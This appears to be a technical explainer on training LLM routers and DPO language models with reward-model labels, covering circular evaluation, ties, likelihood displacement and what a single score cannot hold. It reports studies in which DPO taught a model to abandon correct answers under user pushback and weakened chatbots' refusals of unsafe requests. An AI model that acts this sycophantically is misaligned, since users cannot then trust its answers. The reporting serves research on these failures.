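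The router also did well against a rule that used each prompt's category to pick the model with the best average score in that category, after allowing for cost. The router beat this rule with two of the reward models. With GRM-2B, the rule had slightly lower regret at one point, but at a higher cost. In some categories one model won most of the GRM-2B comparisons, which left little to gain from choosing prompt by prompt. Zooter's method, retrained on the same data, performed similarly to the linear predictors. Hasanaliyev and colleagues conclude that Zooter probably works because expected scores are predictable.

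The test measured cost less realistically, because it treated cost as proportional to a model's number of parameters. Real bills also depend on length, and hard prompts often need longer answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes an extreme case where a router sends 2% of prompts to a model that costs 25 times as much per token. If all prompts use the same number of tokens, routing cuts the total cost by a factor of 17. If each prompt in that 2% uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, the factor is only 1.5.

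### When one reward model trains and grades the router

The evaluations in BEST-Route and in the main experiment of Hasanaliyev and colleagues are circular, because the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the finished router. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, and on 200 of 1,000 test prompts it scores the small model's padded answer above a better one from the large model. A router that has learned the labels perfectly would send all 200 prompts to the small model, and the reward model would grade those mistakes as correct choices.

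A circular test still shows that the labels are predictable from the prompt, because if they were pure noise, the router could not have beaten its own shuffled choices. But biases can be predictable too, for example if the small model pads its answers mainly on history questions. The test is also a fair way to compare two routers trained on the same labels, such as the linear predictors and the retrained Zooter, since both benefit from the same errors.

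The problem is worse for BEST-Route because ArmoRM also influenced which responses were chosen. The small reward model that picks the best of several samples was trained on ArmoRM's rankings, so it tends to pick responses that ArmoRM overrates. Part of the measured benefit of drawing more samples may therefore be higher ArmoRM scores without better responses.

Ding and colleagues also graded BEST-Route with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a response shares with a reference text. At a 60% saving, quality fell by 18% on BLEU and 22% on ROUGE, compared with 0.8% on ArmoRM. The BLEU and ROUGE figures probably exaggerate the loss, since a good answer in different words scores badly on both. BEST-Route still beat the older router on all three measures, so its advantage over that router is better supported than the claim that it gives up less than 1% of quality.

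Hasanaliyev and colleagues also tested the router on 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The router again beat its competitors, including Zooter's method, and nearly matched the rule that was given each question's category. But the training labels here were also based on whether answers were right or wrong, so the result shows that the method works with reliable labels. It doesn't show that a router trained on reward scores would pick the model that answers correctly.

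A direct test trains the router on reward scores and grades it by a different measure, which avoids circularity. Lu and colleagues did this with Zooter and found modest gains. Ong and colleagues also avoided circularity with RouteLLM, which they trained mostly on human votes and graded on public benchmarks.

### Correcting cheap labels

If reward models and LLM judges make systematic errors, a small number of gold labels could be used to correct them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, define the error as a shift that depends on the prompt:

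shift = average quality gain by gold labels − average quality gain by cheap labels

The quality gain is how much better the expensive model's response is than the cheap model's. Suppose that for questions about drug doses, the gold labels give an average gain of 0.4 and the cheap labels give 0.1. The correction adds the difference, 0.3, to each cheap label for these questions, so a label of 0 becomes 0.3. The router picks the expensive model when the predicted gain exceeds a threshold w. With w = 0.25, the correction would move drug-dose questions from the cheap model to the expensive one.

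In practice, few prompts have both kinds of label, so Zhang and colleagues borrow a method from medical statistics. They treat the gold label as a treatment that only some patients received, and the shift as the treatment's effect. One model predicts a prompt's label regardless of its type, and a second predicts how likely the prompt is to have a gold label. They estimate the shift from what those two predictions leave unexplained, add it to every non-gold label, and train the router on all the data.

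The test used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics that physicians helped write. The router chose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. For the gold labels, GPT-5-mini scored each response against the rubric. For the cheap labels, the same model picked the better of the two responses without seeing the rubric. The training data contained 100, 500 or 1,000 gold labels and several thousand cheap ones.

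The corrected routers chose better than a router trained on the gold labels alone, especially when gold labels were scarce. Simply pooling the two kinds of label gave little improvement, even with 1,000 gold labels, because the errors in the cheap labels outweighed the benefit of more data. Zhang and colleagues also found that rescaling the gold labels to match the spread of the cheap ones helped. That step would be essential for reward scores, which have no fixed scale.

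The experiment was easier than many real cases. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts with gold labels at random, so those prompts resembled the rest. Real gold labels often cover only questions with clear answers, and the method can't estimate the shift for kinds of prompt that have no gold labels. The labels being corrected also came from an LLM judge, so nobody yet knows how well the correction would work on a reward model's errors.

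Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *RouteNLP* that a crude score can be good enough for routing labels. They built a router for a company's finance, legal and customer-service tasks and labelled some of the training data with BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the words of a response with those of a reference answer. They say BERTScore exaggerates the differences in quality between models but ranks the models correctly. They consider the exaggeration harmless because their labels record only whether a response reached a fixed threshold.

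To check this, three experts compared the system's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the most expensive model in the pool, on 200 customer-service replies and 200 financial summaries. The router's choices agreed with the experts' judgement in 84–87% of cases. In most of the others, it had sent the prompt to a more expensive model than necessary. However, 8–9% of the answers were substantially worse than GPT-4 Turbo's.

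These labels need accurate scores as well as a correct ranking, because each score is compared with a threshold. If BERTScore rates all answers to one kind of question too low, every model can fail the threshold even though their order is right. Guo and colleagues also note that they haven't checked whether the scores agree with human judgement in new subject areas. Their evidence supports the labels for these tasks, at thresholds tuned to them, more than it supports crude scores in general.

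### Ties and overpayment

The experts in that study called 65% of the comparisons ties. For a router, a tie is an opportunity to save money, because the cheaper model is the right choice whether both answers are good or both are bad. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, measured how often this happens. They count a model as acceptable if its quality is within a tolerance δ of the best model that the budget allows:

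quality of the model ≥ best affordable quality − δ

A router overpays when it picks an acceptable model although a cheaper one is also acceptable.

On RouterBench, a collection of answers from 11 models, at least two acceptable models had different prices on 94.7% of prompts. On MixInstruct, the figure was 14.2%. Much of the difference comes from how the benchmarks measure quality. RouterBench mostly marks answers as right or wrong, so exact ties are common, while MixInstruct uses a continuous score, so they are rare. The MixInstruct figure rose from 0.5% at a tolerance of zero to 14.2% at 0.005 and 44.4% at 0.02.

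Reward scores are also continuous, so the number of ties in a dataset depends on how small a gap an engineer counts as a tie.

As the budget grew, several existing routers on RouterBench sent almost every prompt to GPT-4, the most expensive model, even when a cheaper model would have done as well. Someone who knew all the results in advance and chose the cheapest model in each tie would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of prompts.

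Lai and colleagues trace this to a bias toward expensive models that holds across prompts. They split each router's predicted score for a model into the model's average over all prompts and a remainder specific to the prompt. When an expensive and a cheap model tied, a regression router scored the expensive one higher 97.6% of the time. The figure was 98.6% with the averages alone and 46.0%, close to chance, with the remainders alone. The bias was weaker in routers that reuse the results of similar prompts or learn from pairwise comparisons, and almost absent in routers trained to predict the winning model.

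The router prefers the large model because it averages over similar prompts. Suppose that the large model is right on 80% of all prompts and the small one on 60%, and that both are right on every easy prompt. A router that only partly recognises easy prompts will pull its predictions towards those averages, and may predict 0.95 for the large model and 0.90 for the small one. If it picks the model with the highest prediction within the budget, it will send every easy prompt to the large model.

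Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of models. For each prompt, model A should rank above model B in either of two cases:

- A's quality is higher by more than δ.
- Their qualities are within δ of each other, and A is cheaper.

The loss for each pair has the Bradley–Terry form, and a second loss trains the scores to match the measured quality. To compare routers, Lai and colleagues found the lowest cost at which each one matched the best single model, as a percentage of the cost of always using that model. They also trained a version without the second rule:

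| Benchmark | Prompts with ties at different prices | EquiRouter's cost | Cost without the price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 94.7% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| MMR-Bench (text and images) | 93.2% | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| MixInstruct | 14.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| RouterEval (a larger pool of models) | 97.0% | 77.8% | 78.8% |

EquiRouter had the lowest cost of any router on every benchmark, and many of the others never matched the best single model at any budget. But the price rule saved only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the rest of the design, such as learning from comparisons between models. The rule's effect was small partly because any router has to choose a model before it can see whether the models' answers are equally good.

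Engineers could instead subtract each model's cost from its quality in the training target. When Lai and colleagues tried this, the router's highest average quality on RouterBench fell from about 0.81 to 0.78, because the penalty also applied where the expensive model was better. Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *ReCal* that adding several goals into one reward makes it harder for a router to learn which choice was better.

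Hasanaliyev and colleagues apply the cost penalty λ when the router chooses a model, which keeps it out of the training data. With predictions of 0.95 for the large model and 0.90 for the small one, and the earlier costs of 12 and 1, any λ above about 0.005 would send the easy prompt to the small model. Most of the routers that Lai and colleagues tested had only a budget limit and no such penalty, so some of the overspending came from the rule for choosing a model and not from the labels.

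## Training a language model on reward-model labels

Developers can also use reward-model scores to select the chosen and rejected responses for training a language model. Unlike a router's training examples, these pairs keep the full text of both responses, but the label records only which response scored higher.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from RLHF. In RLHF, training raises the scores of the model's responses but charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a frozen copy called the reference model. The best possible solution gives each response the probability

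new probability = reference probability × e^(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + β × ln Z

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the score gap, and so does any offset that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula:

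margin = β × [ln(new / reference probability of chosen) − ln(new / reference probability of rejected)]

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−margin)))

This loss is computed from two texts and one bit marking which was chosen, without the reward model's scores. At the start of training the model is identical to its reference copy, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. The first update therefore gives equal weight to the apple answers, whose scores differ by about 9, and two goldfish poems whose scores differ by 0.01. Later updates give more weight to pairs with a small or negative margin.

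If β is 0.1, training has to multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 3.5 billion to bring the pair's Bradley–Terry probability to 90%. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this takes a change of only about 6% in the probability of each token.

Engineers can keep the size of the score gap by replacing the bit with a soft label, the Bradley–Terry probability computed from the two scores. They use the same cross-entropy loss as for a router, with 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) as the predicted probability. This loss is lowest when the margin equals the score gap, so a pair of poems with a gap of 0.01 leaves the model almost unchanged. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, which fits the logarithm of the probability ratio directly to a response's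 average preference score against other samples. Both variants replace the bit with a number that doesn't include the reason for the preference.

### How a reason gets through

The wrong apple answer leaves Jane out of the count, but it also differs from the right one in wording and layout. DPO makes whatever is distinctive about the chosen response more likely and whatever is distinctive about the rejected one less likely. A single pair doesn't identify the miscount as the difference that mattered. Over thousands of pairs, layout differences should favour the chosen response about as often as the rejected one and largely cancel, while correct counting repeatedly appears in the chosen responses.

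In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs deliberately built with one consistent difference: the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model wrote 5.9 headings per response on average before training and 81.1 after, turning nearly every word into one. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it stayed at 6.1. The pairs taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings, but contained no information about how many were enough.

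### Picking pairs from many samples

In the original DPO procedure, the model to be trained writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Scoring a response with a reward model takes little compute, so engineers who have one can sample many more responses per prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response, and selected the rejected one by drawing a rank at random. Other engineers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

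The score gap between the two responses in a pair depends on how the pair is chosen. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.1 on average. The best of 16 responses scores on average 1.9 higher than a random one of the other 15 and 3.5 higher than the worst. A wide gap makes it less likely that noise has reversed the label. But the worst of 16 may be obviously broken, such as by stopping mid-sentence, and a model that already avoids this most of the time learns little from that pair.

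Choosing the responses with the highest and lowest scores also tends to select the scores with the largest errors. Suppose all 16 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be about 1.8 too high and the bottom one about 1.8 too low. The dataset then records a gap of 3.5, or a Bradley–Terry probability of 97%, between two equally good responses. If the responses' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top response will score 2.5 above average but be only 1.25 better than average. Drawing more samples makes the overestimate larger.

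This example assumes random errors, which favor different kinds of answers on different prompts. But a reward model that overrates long answers will keep choosing them, and a model trained on its labels with DPO will learn to write long answers, as it learned to use headings. Frick and colleagues looked for such failures by having reward models pick the best of up to 32 responses whose answers could be checked. On a coding benchmark, many reward models picked worse programs when they had more to choose from. InternLM2, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scored a correct program above an incorrect one only 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

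### Labels from model size alone

Geng and colleagues tested whether response pairs need scores. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote every rejected one. They compared this method with Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe in which large models write the responses and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. They used Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model.

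The starting model averaged 57.2 across 11 benchmarks. It reached 63.4 after training on the size-labelled pairs and 63.0 after training on Tülu's own data. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, because the model learns from the difference between two responses even if neither is better than what it could already write. In a separate test, training a Llama model to imitate the chosen responses of weak models lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

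To test how much judging each pair would add, GPT-4o relabelled the size-labelled pairs. It agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on its labels gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size labels. By that measure, labelling pairs by which model wrote each response worked as well as having an LLM judge them. Even if every disagreement were an error in the size labels, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by about four to one, and scattered errors largely cancel out. A reward model's scores might have done better than GPT-4o's labels, but they would have had little room to improve on the size labels here.

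The direction of the label still mattered. When Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model to favour its own responses over those of a smaller Llama model, its average score rose by 0.4 points. With the labels reversed, it fell by 0.7. They also built a dataset from each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in grade increased to about 0.55, then levelled off. But training on pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter model beat one with 32 or 14 billion left the trained model worse than before, possibly because DPO made both responses less likely even though they were very good.

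Model size is also a poor guide to some kinds of quality. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the smaller one. The Tülu model's resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 out of 100 after training on pairs of their answers, compared with 79.1 after training on Tülu's own data. Scoring each pair could in principle have identified the cases where the smaller model's answer was safer.

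The Olmo 3 developers used both kinds of label. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that size-labelled pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different skills, so combining them worked best. Using better models to write the responses did not by itself improve on the previous dataset, and the GPT-judged pairs became useful only after the developers ensured that chosen and rejected responses differed enough in quality.

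### When the label reveals the author

If a larger model writes every chosen response, any habit that distinguishes it from the smaller one predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well. Take a feature such as bullet points, and suppose that guessing "chosen" for the response that has it, with a coin toss when both or neither do, gives an accuracy of

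accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it|

If the large model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the small one in 10%, bullet points predict the label 90% of the time. If the large model is correct 80% of the time and the small one 40%, correctness predicts it only 70% of the time. Bullet points are then easier to learn than correctness, and adding more prompts doesn't change that. A difference between the models can also cancel out overall but remain within each subject, for example if one model uses more headings in maths and the other uses more in coding.

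Reward-model labels weaken this link because the small model's response sometimes scores higher. If the large model's response scores higher in 90% of the pairs, whether or not it uses bullet points, the accuracy of the bullet-point rule falls from 90% to 82%, still well above the 70% accuracy for correctness under the size labels. Mixing responses from many models helps more, since the same model then writes chosen responses for some prompts and rejected ones for others.

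Curci and colleagues tested this on a set of prompts whose original response pairs were written by many models and judged by an LLM. Training on the original pairs raised the average score of every model. When two Qwen models wrote all the responses, half of the trained models got worse, and the others stayed level or improved much less. They repeated the test with other pairs of models on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model. The original data raised its average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points.

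These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data for both a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and Tülu. The two studies used different starting models, prompts and pairs, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. The original dataset in Curci and colleagues' comparison was also labelled by a judge, so its advantage may not come from variety alone. They therefore added more models while still labelling by size, which recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

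A trained model can pick up habits from the chosen side of preference pairs even when no pair displays them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "That's wrong!" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

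About half of the DPO pairs were labeled by model size, with the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chosen over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing their labels lowered that rate to 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no pair in the whole dataset in which a model gave in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the dataset. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1, drawn from a pool of 23 models, caused less than half the increase caused by the full dataset.

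A reward model scoring each of these responses would have had no obvious reason to give any of them a low score. Engineers could catch the problem by measuring the typical behavior of the models that write the responses. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

### When the two responses are too similar

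The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose a chosen and a rejected response both start with a probability of 0.40, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss has fallen because the chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But the combined probability of all other responses has risen from 0.20 to 0.89, and the label contains no information about which of those responses should become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

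In their simplest experiment, they trained a small Olmo model on one prompt to answer "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" instead fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. They explain that the update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of "No" and "Never", which largely cancels out what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

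For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the language model's hidden states. They add up the states of all the tokens in each response, giving one list C for the chosen response and one list R for the rejected one, and compute

CHES = C · R − C · C

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. With C = (2, 1), a rejected response with R = (2, 0) has a CHES of −1, and one with R = (0, 2) has a CHES of −3, so the first is more similar to the chosen response. A longer rejected response usually has a larger R and therefore a higher CHES, so they adjust for length before using the measure to filter data.

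Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of a standard preference dataset with different levels of CHES. The higher the CHES, the more the chosen responses lost probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their final hidden states predicted this loss.

An attempt to make two chatbots better at refusing unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each chatbot wrote two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The chatbots already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were of the same type, usually refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After direct preference optimization (DPO), the refusal rate of Google's Gemma-2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Meta's Llama-3-8B from 74.4% to 33.4%.

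Choosing the winner of such ties at random had much the same effect, which suggests that more accurate scores would not have helped. Although ties help a router save money, training on them harmed the language model here. Requiring a minimum score gap wouldn't reliably remove them, because a reward model may score a polite refusal well above a curt one.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar by length-adjusted CHES, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response also prevented the fall, but improved the rates less. These datasets were small and had a single goal, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chatbot training, where the probability tends to move to other good answers.

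The chosen and rejected responses in a pair can also differ too much. *More is Less* (2025) compared two ways of building safety data. In one, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. In the other, the model wrote both and a reward model ranked them. A simple classifier could easily tell chosen from rejected responses in the GPT-4o pairs, and models trained on such separable data were less safe. The safest models came from moderately separable data. The score gap doesn't measure separability, so engineers have to compare the texts.

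### Reward-model accuracy and the trained model

Frick and colleagues tested directly whether better labels produce better language models. Nine reward models each labelled pairs from the same pool of responses, and training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on each set of labels gave nine models in total. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared these with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes.

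Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B had a rating of 1178. The best of the nine trained versions reached 1216, close to the 1228 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Four of the nine ended slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

The best predictor of these ratings was accuracy on single pairs, or how often a reward model agreed with a human vote. The correlation was 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest subjects. Scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used test of reward models, correlated negatively with the ratings.

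How well a reward model ranked whole language models was almost no help in predicting how useful it was for training. Feng and colleagues' evidence for reward-model labels was agreement on such rankings, so it may not carry over to labels for training pairs.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be an overestimate, just like the highest of 16 noisy scores.

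Later work supports a weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that accuracy predicted how well 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87. But when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, which trains on the scores themselves, those with at least moderate accuracy generally gave similar results. The exceptions were reward models built on a different base model from the language model being trained, or trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of these gave poor results despite high accuracy.

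### Choosing a reward model for each pair

Combining reward models with different strengths should improve accuracy in the weakest subjects. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) built BayesianRouter, which picks one of four small reward models to label each pair of responses. They used it with online DPO, in which the language model keeps writing new responses as it trains, so it needs new labels throughout training.

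The system first learns from about 50,000 human-labeled pairs to predict which reward models will choose correctly, given the prompt and both responses. During DPO, it estimates how useful each reward model is for different kinds of pair and tracks the uncertainty of each estimate. For every new pair, it draws a random value for each reward model, based on that estimate and its uncertainty, and uses the model with the highest value. Reward models with uncertain estimates are therefore still used occasionally. Only one reward model runs per pair, whereas a majority vote needs all four.

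Wu and Lu compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts with GPT-4 as judge, and tested them on school maths problems (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU):

| Source of the labels | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model for that test | 61.9% | 74.5% | 57.0% |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8% | 74.2% | 56.7% |
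| Random choice for each pair | 58.4% | 73.5% | 56.1% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 75.7% | 57.4% |

BayesianRouter did best on every test, but never by much more than one point. The best single reward model differed between tests, and engineers wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

Wu and Lu checked the labels on 2,939 pairs with known answers. At least one of the four reward models was right on every pair, so always choosing a correct model would have scored 100%. BayesianRouter's labels were correct 88.2% of the time, against 87.7% for the best single reward model and 85.6% for the majority vote. On pairs that resembled its training data, the first stage alone reached 90.3%, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model, so much of the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar pairs.

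The feedback during DPO may be part of the reason. BayesianRouter has no gold labels at that point, so it uses a low DPO loss as a sign that it picked a good reward model. The loss is low when a label agrees with the language model's existing preference, so BayesianRouter can rate a reward model highly for labels that match the language model's mistakes. In the replay, this online stage raised label accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

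## What a single score cannot represent

A more accurate reward model corrects labels that favour the worse response. But even perfect scores would leave some of the information in a pair of responses out of the labels, because a reward model scores each response separately and only for quality.

### Three equally good answers

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner that takes 20 minutes. Answer A gives a recipe for chickpea curry, answer B gives the same recipe in different words, and answer C gives a recipe for a mushroom omelette. All three are equally good, so an accurate reward model gives each the same score, say 2.0.

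A and B are semantically consistent, while A and C are not. But all three have a score of 2.0, so any calculation that uses only the scores, even one made by a large neural network, gives the same result for both pairs. For example, the score gap is 0 and the Bradley–Terry probability is 0.5 for each pair.

Improving the reward model doesn't help. A poor one might score A at 2.1, B at 2.0 and C at 1.4, and the wider gap between A and C would happen to match the difference in meaning, but a better reward model would remove that gap because the answers are equally good. Sampling more responses doesn't help either. If the small model always suggests curry and the large model always suggests an omelette, both mean scores are still 2.0. The same problem occurs with equally bad answers, such as two that name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one that names Melbourne.

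One number can hold a whole text, so a score's limits don't come from its being a single number. With a two-digit code for each letter, from 01 for "a" to 26 for "z", the word "fish" becomes 0.06091908. Longer texts need more digits, but a program could decode any two of these numbers and compare what the texts mean. An engineer could even put a quality score in the first few digits and the text in the rest.

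Reward models don't produce such numbers, because their training loss depends only on how well the score gaps predict preferences. If people like A and C equally, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, so training doesn't push the network to encode the dish. Computers also often store scores in 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 different values, far too few to encode a recipe.

The last hidden state, with its thousands of numbers, can still differ between A and C. The linear layer removes this difference when it reduces the state to a weighted sum. For example, if a state has two numbers and both weights are 1, the states (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a score of 4.

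### How much information a label can hold

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A hard label has two possible values, so it holds at most one bit about the pair of responses. It holds less if one value is more common. If a share p of the labels are "small", the average is

information per label = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

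The entropy of a hard label is 1 bit when half the labels are "small", 0.72 bits when 20% are, and 0.29 bits when 5% are. Ten thousand hard labels therefore hold at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text, although the labeled responses may run to millions of words.

A soft label can hold more bits because it has many more possible values, but the extra bits describe only the size of the score gap. For the dinner answers, the soft label is 0.5 whether or not the recipes match.

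Over a whole dataset, score gaps can still be a rough guide to semantic consistency. Suppose 40% of pairs are consistent, and the gap is below 0.5 in 90% of those pairs and in 30% of the others. Then two thirds of the pairs with a gap below 0.5 are consistent, and an engineer who treated all of them as consistent would be wrong about the other third. If the dataset recorded only whether each gap was below 0.5, the engineer could not tell from those records which pairs were mislabeled.

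The texts determine the scores, the scores determine the gap, and the gap determines the label. Each step can lose information about the texts, but none can add any. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. A gap of 0.5 might come from scores of 2.6 and 2.1 or from −7.0 and −7.5, and the label "large" might come from a gap of 0.5 or of 9. Softmax, Platt scaling and thresholds transform the remaining information but do not restore what an earlier step lost.

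The theorem applies only to steps that have no other source of information. A router also reads the prompt, which can help predict whether two models will agree. For example, most models name the same capital for France but write different poems about a goldfish. But to learn this, a router would need training examples that record whether the responses agreed, which labels made from scores don't. Engineers can still compare the two responses in a DPO dataset.

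### The case for one score

None of this matters if a score equals the true value of a response to the user, and the router's job is to provide the most value for the money. For any prompt, the large model is then the right choice when

mean score of large − mean score of small > λ × (cost of large − cost of small)

where the means cover all the responses each model might write. The texts affect this rule only through the expected score gap. If two prompts have the same expected gap and the same costs, they have the same best choice, even if the models agree word for word on one prompt and write completely different answers to the other. Someone who had read every possible response could not choose a better model.

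Engineers can also train a router to follow this rule using only score gaps, because a router learns the average label of similar prompts and the rule depends only on the average gap. For the dinner request, the average gap is 0, so the router should pick the cheaper model whichever dish that model suggests.

On this view, dropping the texts is an advantage. Suppose the two models' answers differ in meaning on 60% of prompts but are equally good on half of those. A router that used the large model whenever it expected a difference would waste money on 30% of all prompts. A router also needs less training data when it has to learn only one quantity.

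The argument supports using the score gap more than the hard label, because a model can win more comparisons and still have the lower mean score.

### Where that case fails

If the scores are wrong, some of the discarded information becomes useful again. Suppose each question has one correct answer, but the reward model can't check it and gives every fluent answer the same score. The large model is right 90% of the time and the small model 60%, independently of each other, and when both are wrong, their answers differ.

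The models then agree on 54% of the questions and are both right on all of them, so the small, cheaper model is the better choice there. On the other 46%, only the large model is right in 78% of cases and only the small model in 13%, so "large" is usually the better label. But the score gap is 0 on every question, so an engineer who sends ties to the cheaper model would label them all "small". Comparing the meanings of the answers would separate the two groups, though it wouldn't show which answer was correct. How much a router gains from this depends on how often real reward models give similar scores to conflicting answers.

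A single score is also not enough when engineers want the small model to reproduce the large model's answers. For example, a company's lawyers may have approved what the large model tells customers about refunds, so a different answer could cause trouble even if a reader would like it just as much. If the large model wrote answer A, the small model would pass with answer B and fail with answer C, but engineers couldn't tell this from the scores.

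A single number could still serve as the label here, such as the probability that the two responses mean the same thing. But it would have to come from a model that takes both responses as input, and a reward model takes only one at a time. The limit therefore applies to scores for separate responses, not to all single-number labels.

Finally, engineers may reuse a label for a purpose they didn't plan for. A stored score gap remains useful if prices change, because only λ has to change, but it is less useful if the definition of quality changes. Suppose a score is the sum of points for accuracy and brevity, and one response earns 2 + 1 while another earns 1 + 2. If the company later sells the system to hospitals and counts accuracy double, the totals should be 5 and 4, but engineers can't work that out from two stored scores of 3.

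How responses relate to each other can also matter for a new purpose. An app that shows two dinner suggestions side by side should pair the curry with the omelette, not with a reworded suggestion of the same curry. The scores don't measure how different two suggestions are, so they provide no reason to prefer either pair.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Scores also force responses into an order. If X scores higher than Y, and Y higher than Z, then X must score higher than Z. The combined preferences of several people don't have to follow this rule. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

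- Annotator 1: X, Y, Z
- Annotator 2: Y, Z, X
- Annotator 3: Z, X, Y

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Scores that rank X above Y and Y above Z match the first two majorities but not the third. Every other ranking also contradicts at least one majority.

Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, give the exact condition under which scores can reproduce a set of preference gaps. For every three items, the gaps around the loop must add up to zero:

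gap(X over Y) + gap(Y over Z) + gap(Z over X) = 0

Gaps between scores always meet this condition, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Any other set of gaps splits in exactly one way into differences between scores and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce.

For example, if X beats Y by 2, Y beats Z by 2, and X beats Z by 1, the margins around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X add up to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the cyclic part is 1 per step. Removing it leaves X ahead of Y by 1, Y ahead of Z by 1, and X ahead of Z by 2. Scores of 1 for X, 0 for Y and −1 for Z reproduce these margins.

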